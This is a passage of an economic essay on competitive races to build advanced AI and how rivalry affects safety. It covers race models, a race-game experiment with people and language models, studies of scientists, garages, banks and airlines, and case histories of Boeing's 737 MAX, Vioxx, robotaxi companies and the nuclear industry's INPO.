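If one of the three labs in Gan's model slows to the common-rule pace on its own, its rivals slow down too, from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

By Gan's formulas, the lab would then finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff would drop by about a fifth, even though everyone would be more likely to survive. A lab that cared only about its payoff would therefore keep racing.

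Open publication works much better in the model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each lab's research would also make everyone's AI arrive sooner and add to everyone's danger in the same proportion. The labs would then voluntarily choose the same pace as under the common rule.

Real publication would fall short of this. Labs could delay it or keep their best ideas private, and foreign rivals could use what the labs published. Gan also treats the catastrophe as AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, so the model leaves out the danger that criminals or hostile governments would misuse the findings.

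The White House accord sets no limit on speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, but its audits could make the race safer. If the audits led every lab to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The labs would give up some of the added safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same share of computing power for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent.

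Audits may help more than this suggests. Gan's labs choose one speed and keep it, so unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, they can't slow down when an audit shows that a rival has slowed.

### Promising the prize away

A windfall clause is a promise to give part of any enormous profits to good causes, which reduces the prize for winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, adds such a promise to Armstrong's model. Winning becomes less attractive, so firms have less reason to cut safety.

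Firms can gain from the promise themselves. In the earlier table's two-firm race for a prize of 300, each firm expects +47. If both promise to give away everything, neither gains by winning, and the risk of catastrophe disappears. Each would prefer this if it valued the donation at 47 or more, about a sixth of the money. With five firms, each expects −103 without the promise, so even firms that put no value on the donations would make the promise.

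A leader that already knows it is ahead may also agree. If its lead is large enough to bring the risk down to 40 percent, its expected payoff without the agreement is 0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 300 = 60. If every firm promises to give up 57 percent of the prize, the leader can be fully safe without losing its place, and it keeps 129. But a leader far enough ahead to be perfectly safe already would only lose money by signing.

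Every competitor has to sign the clause, because a firm that stayed out would benefit from the safer race and still keep its winnings. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest that the clause take effect only once all competitors have joined. Signatories must also believe that the winner will pay, but a company that controls AGI might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

Another weakness of the model is its assumption that somebody always builds AGI and that building it costs nothing. A real company that had promised to give away the whole prize couldn't recover its development costs, and its investors would probably stop funding the race. That would also prevent a catastrophe, but it would make it much harder to get companies to make the promise. Under Tan's formula for sharing the prize with the follower, the winner gives up less, though still close to half.

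### People and language models in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies in a simplified race. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

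Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round, but they exposed the winner, though not the loser, to a setback that would wipe out all the winner's earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

A small advantage was worth a lot in this game. If both players chose Safe for nine rounds, each would earn 59 points. A player who made one Unsafe choice against a rival who made none would win the whole prize and expect 99 points even at the 90 percent maximum. This resembles Polborn's race, where a slightly stronger product takes the market.

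Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to each other. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

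The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect of being behind was in the opposite direction.

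The groups also differed in ways other than risk. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and about 70 percent of its members were South African, compared with less than a quarter of the 60 percent group. More importantly, the prize was the same for everyone, so the experiment can't show whether a bigger prize would have made people take more risk. It also didn't include a shared catastrophe, since a player could avoid the setback by staying Safe.

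*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compares how seven language models and the people in the original experiment played the first five rounds of the same game.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as people's, but it responded far less to what its opponent had just done. People also varied much more than most of the models. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never did when it was high.

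When the instructions described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often. The models' choices depended so much on the instructions that they are poor evidence of what a company's leaders would do.

It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent. Pham and colleagues didn't report the same test for the seven models in the table.

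Other races had three to five players. Without a description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the description made the executive bolder, it chose Unsafe more often when leading or tied than when last. Unsafe choices move a player forward faster, so this reversal may have occurred only because the boldest players had already reached the front.

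## Measured effects of competition on safety in other industries

The people in the online race game stood to win £2, but economists have also measured how rivalry affects quality and safety when careers and businesses are at stake. Of the groups they have studied, scientists competing to publish a discovery first are most like companies competing to build AGI first.

### Scientists who fear being scooped

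Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so researchers can judge the quality of a team's work separately from the protein's importance. Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores in *Race to the Bottom* to test whether competition lowers quality.

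A team can improve a protein structure by spending longer on growing crystals and refining its model, but the longer it takes, the more likely a rival is to publish first. Important proteins attract the most rivals, so Hill and Stein expected teams to rush their most important work and do it worst. They ranked about 16,000 structures by how many citations each was likely to earn, using only facts a team would know at the start, such as the species the protein came from. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of the ranking with those at the 10th.

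Teams raced each other on about 10 percent of the important proteins, compared with 6 percent of the others. Teams finished the important ones about two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality scores follow a bell curve, the structure of a typical important protein is worse than about three-quarters of the structures of the others.

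Allowing for the size of proteins, since important ones might be harder to solve, reduced the estimate by only a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded consortia that try to solve as many kinds of protein as possible and care less about being first. These groups publish papers on 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other teams. The quality of their structures also fell as importance rose, but by much less. The difference between the two groups' declines, 0.4 standard deviations, is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition.

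The most direct test gave a weaker result. Hill and Stein did not detect lower quality in structures that had actually been in a race. They attribute this to teams responding to the fear of a rival, often without knowing whether they have one. To get around this, they compared human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses, with other proteins. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the quality of their structures was about 0.2 standard deviations lower. This is evidence about competition only if nothing else makes the structures of human proteins worse.

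Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined having early results for a project. Some read that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that a rival was unlikely. The first group expected to submit a paper after 11 months and the second after 17, but the first group planned only 3.4 percent fewer quality checks. They may have expected to work longer hours instead, or may have been reluctant to admit that they would cut corners. Only about a tenth of the people invited took part, but a larger survey found similar responses in most of the other sciences it covered.

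In structural biology, the reward for coming first is smaller than scientists think. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races in which rival teams had each deposited the same structure before the other's became public. The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations, or 44 percent of the two papers' total. If we treat citations as the value that the teams divide, the prize for being first, measured as the difference between their shares, was about 12 out of 100. The 822 structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected the loser to get 59 percent fewer citations, which would make the prize about 42. They also estimated the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent, but it was actually about 3 percent.

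Scooped scientists also received 20 percent fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34 percent fewer. The loser in this race still keeps far more than Tan's follower, who gets almost nothing, yet teams rush anyway. AI companies could therefore cut corners even if they don't believe the winner will take everything. They could also be misjudging what second place is worth, as the biologists did.

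Some journals now give teams that have just been scooped a grace period to submit their papers for consideration. This is a small version of Tan's proposal to guarantee the follower a share.

### Garages that compete by passing dirty cars

A rushed protein structure mostly causes trouble for other scientists, whereas a careless vehicle emissions test can benefit the customer while exposing the public to pollution. New York State licenses private garages to carry out the tests and sets the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't attract drivers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. They gain repeat business from this, and repairs and servicing for one car can bring in more than $2,000 a year.

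Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages and other testing stations between 2007 and 2010. They controlled for model, age, mileage and neighborhood. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Only 7 percent of cars fail, so each extra rival led a station to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival had roughly three times that effect. Pass rates kept rising until a station had five or six rivals nearby.

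The pattern is hard to explain otherwise, although nobody saw the mechanics cheat and stations don't choose their locations at random. Stations that tested only the vehicles of a company or public body, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Ordinary stations also didn't become more lenient with luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around.

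The effect of competition depended most on the age of the car. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets some of the computer's self-checks. The rules allowed cars built before 2001 to take the test with two incomplete checks and newer cars with only one, so older cars were easier to pass fraudulently. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 percentage points among older cars but had almost no effect among newer ones. Age itself may explain part of the difference, but competition seems to do much less damage when a test is hard to fake.

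If AI companies can choose their own evaluators, those evaluators would have the same reason to be lenient. Customers can also push the companies themselves to be lax, which is why Anthropic's rivals can cite its strict biological safeguards when selling against it.

New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead the "race to the bottom", but their estimates suggest this is true only in crowded areas. With no rivals nearby, a new station's pass rate was nearly one percentage point lower than an established station's. A new station would need more than four nearby rivals to become more lenient than an established one, and the average station had fewer than two.

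New stations have few customers and need to attract more to survive; 40 percent of them closed within a year. An established station could lose a steady business if the state revoked its license, as it did to 66 stations in 2010. This difference fits the idea that existing profits make a firm careful, but Bennett and colleagues didn't measure profits, so the new stations might just be desperate for customers.

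### What a bank has to lose

The argument that a profitable business makes its owner careful comes mainly from banking. A firm's franchise value, or charter value for a bank, is the future profits it would lose if it failed. Suppose a bank can make risky loans that earn an extra 10 with 90 percent probability and otherwise ruin it. Limited liability and deposit insurance leave other people to cover its debts, so the owners lose only the franchise. If the franchise is worth 100, the loans have an expected value to the owners of 9 − 10 = −1, and the bank avoids them. New competitors that cut the franchise value to 50 would raise the loans' expected value to 9 − 5 = +4, and the bank would make them.

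Keeley (1990) applied this idea to American banks in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*. He argued that limits on competition had made bank charters valuable, and that banks became reckless when competition eroded that value. Deposit insurance had given banks a reason to gamble from the start, because it charged them all the same rate however risky they were, but serious trouble began only in the early 1980s, after about half a century in which the system worked well. Keeley tested his explanation on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. Those with more valuable charters held more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first, and paid less to borrow from large uninsured depositors.

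Those depositors had their own money at risk, so the interest they demanded is good evidence of how safe they thought each bank was. But good management may make a bank both valuable and safe without one causing the other, and interest rates also changed sharply during those years.

Deregulation is a better test because it changed how much competition banks faced without any single bank choosing it. In the 1980s and 1990s, American states began admitting banks from other states, at different times and often from only a few states at first. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) assumes that a bank faced more new competition if it was close to a state whose banks could now enter, so when California opened to Arizona, banks in southern California were more affected than banks in the north. This makes it possible to compare banks in the same state and year.

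Their sample covered 446 bank holding companies between 1987 and 1995. When a bank went from fairly low competition (the 25th percentile) to fairly high competition (the 75th), its share price became about 50 percent more volatile and its losses on the worst trading days rose by about half. Jiang and colleagues also found that banks' profits and charter values fell, and that banks moved into less traditional business and lent to more new customers. These findings all fit Keeley's account, though the volatility alone could have come from competition making profits less certain, even if banks lent as carefully as before.

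Other studies of deregulation suggest the opposite. Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) found that it reduced the share of loans on which borrowers had stopped paying. Berger, Öztekin and Roman (2017), in *How Does Competition Affect Bank Capital Structure?*, found that it led banks to set higher capital targets, whereas Keeley expected competition to leave them with less capital. The 2017 finding doesn't necessarily contradict Jiang and colleagues' result, because a bank might take larger risks and hold more capital against them. The extra capital would soften the consequences of those risks.

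Competition also seems to have made banks report more honestly. In *Competition and Bank Opacity* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2016), banks that faced more competition manipulated their provisions for bad loans less and had to correct their accounts less often. Competition had the opposite effect in emissions testing, where drivers don't want accurate tests. Since investors do want accurate accounts, the effect of competition may depend on whether the people a firm is trying to please benefit from accurate information.

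The 2008 financial crisis adds to the evidence against Keeley. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* compares American states and concludes that banks facing less competition took more risks and were more likely to fail. Deregulation had happened too early to serve as a natural experiment for the crisis years, so other differences between the states could explain the result. In theory, competition might also make banks safer by lowering the interest that borrowers pay, which can attract safer borrowers and give them less reason to gamble.

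Overall, the banking studies provide stronger evidence that a franchise encourages caution than that competition makes banks dangerous. Competition also changes what borrowers, investors and regulators do, and some of those changes reduce risk.

### Airlines and workplaces short of money

*Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), by the economist Nancy Rose, found a similar result with actual accidents at 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, especially the smaller airlines. Serious accidents are rare, which makes the link hard to measure precisely. The study is also not direct evidence about competition, and American flying kept getting safer after the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978.

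An unprofitable airline has less to lose from a crash, but it also has less money for maintenance and training. Newer research suggests that a shortage of money can affect safety on its own. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) that injury rates rose when companies had more debt or their cash flow fell, and declined when cash flow improved. Omesh Kini and colleagues (2017) found that companies with more debt were more likely to recall faulty products.

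Pressure to reach a target can have a similar effect in companies that aren't short of cash. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017) that injuries and illnesses were 5 to 15 percent more common at companies that only just met or beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them easily. Managers close to a target may have pushed workers harder or put off spending on safety. A company that expects to beat its rival to AGI by a few weeks would be under the same kind of pressure.

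### Is a leading AI company a bank or a laboratory?

These studies suggest that firms are careful when they have profits to protect and hasty when they have a prize to win. The best evidence of haste comes from the research on biologists, and the best evidence of caution comes from Keeley's research on banks. The findings on garages are consistent with both patterns but can't prove either. The airline findings are evidence of caution only if unprofitable airlines had more accidents because they had less to lose, rather than because they were short of money for maintenance.

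A disaster could wipe out most of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation. But very little of that value comes from the business it already has. In the third quarter, its profit before stock-based pay and charitable charges was running at about $10 billion a year. If that profit lasted forever without growing, it would be worth about $100 billion at a discount rate of 10 percent, or 7 percent of the valuation. The rest depends on growth, and much of that growth depends on models Anthropic hasn't built yet.

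An AI company could lose its franchise to a rival with a better model even if it avoided every mistake, whereas a protected bank in the 1960s could keep its franchise just by avoiding mistakes. Existing profits that a rival would take by developing a better model first therefore give the company a reason to hurry. For the same reason, Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist would outspend a newcomer for a patent.

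If an accident and a rival's success would each destroy a company's whole franchise, the size of the franchise no longer affects the choice, because a larger franchise increases both losses equally. Suppose that working faster cuts the chance of losing the business to a rival by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of a ruinous accident by 3. The company should then speed up whether it is worth $1.5 trillion or $1 billion.

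Google looks more like a bank, because its search and advertising business was already very profitable before the current race. It had capable chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, but was slow to offer them to the public and then hurried to catch up. Having a profitable business to protect seems to have made Google cautious until a rival threatened that business. The leading AI companies probably behave more like laboratories afraid of being scooped, even though some have as much to protect as any bank.

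### When one failure would hit every rival

In none of these industries could one firm's mistake destroy all its competitors. A bank that avoids risky lending usually survives when a reckless rival fails, and may gain the rival's customers, so caution is a good way to protect its franchise. Financial crises are a partial exception because failures can spread, but most banks survive those too. But in a race to AGI, a careful company could lose everything in a catastrophe that its rival caused.

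To show how much this changes, the table adds an existing business to the two-firm example. The firm would lose that business if its rival succeeded or if a catastrophe hit the firm. The chance of catastrophe is still 30 percent, and the firm is still sure to win if it builds.

| A catastrophe hits | Existing business at stake | Firm builds | Rival builds instead | Advantage of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
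| Only the firm that causes it | 0 | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| Only the firm that causes it | 100 | −55 | −70 | +15 |
| Both firms | 0 | −25 | −90 | +65 |
| Both firms | 100 | −55 | −190 | +135 |

The first row is closest to Keeley's banks. The firm holds back even if it is certain its rival will build, because the loss of 300 falls only on whoever takes the risk. In the second row, the fear of losing its existing business to the rival is just enough to make the firm build. In the last two rows, holding back no longer protects the firm from the loss of 300, so the main reason for a bank's caution is gone. In all four cases, the firm does better not to build if its rival also holds back. So evidence that a franchise makes banks careful applies to AI companies only to the extent that each company expects its own restraint to reduce the danger from the others.

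The mistakes in these studies were also small, frequent and mostly repairable. Later teams solved many of the rushed protein structures again and recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion over the archive's history. If a catastrophe destroyed every AI company, nobody would be left to redo the work. Researchers can measure the effects of competition on car tests because there were 28 million of them, but they can't use the size of those effects to predict how much competition raises the chance of such a catastrophe, which has never happened.

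Shared danger could also make AI companies easier to restrain than the firms in these studies. A strict garage loses customers to a lenient neighbor, and it benefits from the neighbor's honesty only by keeping those customers. An AI company that fears a common catastrophe benefits directly when its rival becomes safer, even if neither gains business. Unlike a structural biologist worried about being scooped, it therefore has a reason to share safety research and pay for inspections of both companies.

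## Four industries in which rivals faced a safety risk

Statistics on car tests and proteins show how competition changes quality on average, but not what decision-makers knew. Official investigations and court cases sometimes reveal this. They also make it possible to compare what a company saved by taking a shortcut with what the disaster cost it.

### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with engines expected to burn up to 15 percent less fuel. Boeing was planning an entirely new plane for later in the decade. A few months later, the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, told Boeing that he was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. By August 2011, Boeing had decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion,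 compared with $10 billion for a new plane.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes what followed. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, maintained that the plane had met the rules. Boeing was short of time because Airbus was already taking orders, but it wasn't short of money. Between 2013 and 2019, it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares.

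The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. The plane had two sensors measuring the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in a simulator. It promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots couldn't switch freely between the old 737 and the new one. In 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Managers also rejected a backup speed indicator, partly because it might have required simulator training.

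Boeing had warnings from its own staff. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2015, an engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set MCAS off. In March 2016, managers gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail at low speed. Hours later, FAA officials who didn't know about the change let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

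A faulty sensor triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

By January 2020, Boeing had taken $18.6 billion in charges for the grounding, according to FreightWaves' *MAX grounding pushes Boeing to $1 billion fourth-quarter loss*. Boeing (2020) reported a net loss of $636 million for 2019, after a $10.5 billion profit in 2018. Its deliveries fell from 806 planes to 380, while Airbus delivered 863.

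Boeing had more than 3,600 orders when the FAA approved the plane. If simulator training had forced it to give every buyer the $1 million per plane it promised Southwest, it would have owed $3.6 billion. With a potential loss of $18.6 billion, avoiding the training made financial sense only if the chance of such a disaster was below about 19 percent. Relying on one sensor was an even worse bet. If using both had cost $200 million, which is only a guess, the chance would have had to be below about 1 percent.

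The real risk was far higher. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS the planes would have more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or about one every two years. The design therefore carried an expected loss for Boeing from the start, but nobody there seems to have calculated the odds, so the company apparently accepted that loss without anyone deciding to. The project's chief engineer told the committee that he had learned of the 2012 simulator result only in 2020.

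After the first crash, both Boeing and the FAA knew about the danger and let the planes keep flying. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. Its estimate of the crash risk covered 4,800 planes over 30 years. Scaled down to the 387 planes in service by March and the seven months until July, it implies about a 2 percent chance of another crash before the fix. At that risk, the expected cost to Boeing of a second crash was about $0.4 billion, probably less than the cost of grounding the fleet.

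But continuing to fly looked like a good bet only if one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly, as the FAA had assumed, and the evidence already contradicted that assumption. Two crews had already had the fault in flight. One crashed, and the other recovered with the help of an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. If one pilot in ten would have failed, the chance of a second crash was about 21 percent, and the expected cost to Boeing was about $4 billion.

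Boeing paid for much of the financial damage, but passengers bore the worst of the harm. In 2021 it agreed to pay a $243.6 million criminal penalty, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to victims' families, according to NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*. A second deal in 2025 added about $445 million for the families, Fortune (2025) reports. Together the two funds equal about $2.7 million for each person killed. Families could also sue, and a Chicago jury awarded one family $29 million in August 2026 (BSS's *US jury awards $29 mn damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family* (2026)). A judge dismissed the criminal case before trial in November 2025 at the government's request, though he made clear that he disagreed, according to Wicho's *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (2025).

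### Vioxx against Celebrex

Merck had more direct evidence of danger than Boeing did, and people inside the company discussed it. In the late 1990s, Merck was racing to sell a new kind of painkiller meant to cause fewer stomach ulcers. Searle, working with Pfizer, won US approval for Celebrex in December 1998, and Merck won approval for Vioxx in May 1999. The companies then competed through advertising and through large trials meant to prove that their drugs were easier on the stomach. In 2000, Merck spent about $160 million advertising Vioxx to American consumers.

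Merck's VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with four taking naproxen. If the drugs had been equally risky, luck would have produced a split at least that bad for Vioxx in only about one in 1,300 trials.

Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. To explain the whole difference in heart attacks, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of them, whereas aspirin prevents perhaps a third. Berman (2021) argues from internal emails that Merck's scientists knew Vioxx was raising the risk while the company promoted the drug.

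The published paper left out three of the 20 heart attacks. At least two of its authors had known about them for four and a half months, according to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ. Merck said they happened after the trial's cutoff date. Celebrex's sponsors also reported results selectively. The main report of their trial gave only six months of results, although the study had run longer and the full data showed no clear benefit for the stomach.

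Merck never completed a trial designed to measure Vioxx's risk to the heart. A study of whether the drug prevented growths in the colon found that it doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke, and Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*, a later analysis of published and unpublished trials suggested that the danger could have been clear by 2001.

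Vioxx brought in about $9 billion between the start of 2001 and its withdrawal. Merck later paid $4.85 billion to settle patients' claims, $950 million to end a government case and $830 million to shareholders. With lawyers' fees, the total was about $8 billion.

Suppose Merck kept 80 cents of each dollar of Vioxx sales after variable costs, and a prominent warning from 2001 would have halved sales but prevented the later claims. The warning would have cost Merck $3.6 billion, so avoiding it made financial sense if Merck thought the chance of an $8 billion bill was below 45 percent. The warning might also have kept Vioxx on the market. If that had been worth another $1 billion a year for five years, the threshold would have been 28 percent.

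Merck's choice may therefore have looked profitable to people who believed the naproxen theory, and like a losing bet to anyone who took the trial at face value. The choice was much worse for patients. David Graham, a safety expert at the Food and Drug Administration, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Divided among those cases, the patients' settlement comes to about $35,000 to $55,000 each.

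Pfizer, which had taken over Celebrex, didn't profit from its rival's disaster for long. In December 2004, a trial found that large doses of Celebrex also raised the risk of heart problems, and the drug's sales fell from $3.3 billion in 2004 to $1.7 billion in 2005. Each company's hidden risk threatened the other's business, but the companies didn't restrain each other, since neither could see the other's unpublished data and both wanted the same patients.

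### Robotaxis: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said in 2016 that if Uber wasn't at least tied for first in developing self-driving cars, a rival with cheaper driverless rides would put it out of business. Google's project, later called Waymo, had a head start of several years.

Uber was testing self-driving cars on public roads with a person behind the wheel to take over when necessary. In late 2017, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A manager warned executives by email in March 2018 that the cars were crashing too often and that some of the backup drivers weren't properly trained. Days later, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

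The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The backup driver was watching a television show on her phone, and Uber rarely checked whether its drivers were paying attention.

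By cutting the crew, Uber saved one person's wages in each test car but lost nine months of testing. The cut was a bad decision even given what was known at the time, because the manager's warning described almost exactly what could go wrong. In December 2020, Uber sold the project to a smaller company, Aurora, and invested $400 million in the buyer. The backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors didn't charge Uber.

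Cruise, owned by General Motors, came closer to winning. In August 2023, California allowed it to run paid driverless taxis across San Francisco around the clock, even though city officials complained that its cars had blocked fire engines. Cruise planned to expand quickly to other cities. That October, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

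More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to lawyers Cruise hired to investigate. Yet nobody at the meeting pointed it out. Managers had meant to show regulators a video without comment, but a poor internet connection interrupted it. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. Cruise was fined only about $2 million, but it had no business without permits and public trust. General Motors stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion, blaming growing competition and the cost of expanding.

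The expansion may have been a reasonable gamble, since a human driver caused the initial collision and few people would have predicted the dragging. Staying silent about the dragging was a poor gamble, because it put the whole company at risk to avoid a possible temporary suspension.

Waymo now has by far the strongest position of the three. It was serving 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, it opened to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*) and added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its cars completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September. But they carried no passenger for nearly half their miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A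 Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so being first doesn't guarantee a large profit.

Waymo says that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025, with about 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same places. But it recalled its software that December after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses.

Waymo's slow pace was partly unintended. In 2018 it announced plans to buy up to 62,000 minivans, far more than it ever put on the road. It could wait because its parent, Alphabet, kept funding it. Still, the slowest of the three companies is the only one left in the business. Crashes drove out its two rivals, and Waymo kept its permits.

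### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The companies that ran American nuclear plants had no such chance to gain from one another's accidents. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted, though little radiation escaped.

The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and the operators there had made a similar mistake without serious harm. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. Sending it would have cost almost nothing. The cleanup took 14 years and cost about $1 billion, but the owner had only $300 million of property insurance. This was a losing bet, though again nobody had made it deliberately.

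The accident also hurt other operators, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing new licenses for about a year and ordered expensive changes at plants across the country. Utilities concluded that another accident anywhere could end the industry. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), led by a retired admiral, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared vulnerability.

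INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who spend around two weeks watching how the plant runs and then grade it from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, which makes it easier for staff to speak openly. But at a private annual meeting, chief executives learn how their plants compare, and Rees found that they hated to look bad in front of one another.

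The utilities jointly own a company that insures their plants against damage and lost production. It requires members to belong to INPO and, unlike the Price-Anderson pool, can charge higher premiums to a plant with poor grades, so a poor grade can be expensive as well as embarrassing. As co-owners of the insurer, the utilities also have a financial reason to want strict inspections of one another's plants.

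INPO's peer pressure also depends on the regulator, and at the Peach Bottom plant it worked much better once the NRC had shown that it would close a plant. For years INPO warned the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the top two executives soon left.

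Even INPO and the NRC together can fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin metal lining. INPO's inspectors had missed the problem, and the NRC had let the owner keep the plant running for several more weeks by postponing the inspection that found it.

The chemical industry tried a similar approach with less success. Its Responsible Care program, which American companies adopted after the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India, at first had neither outside inspectors nor penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than nonmembers.

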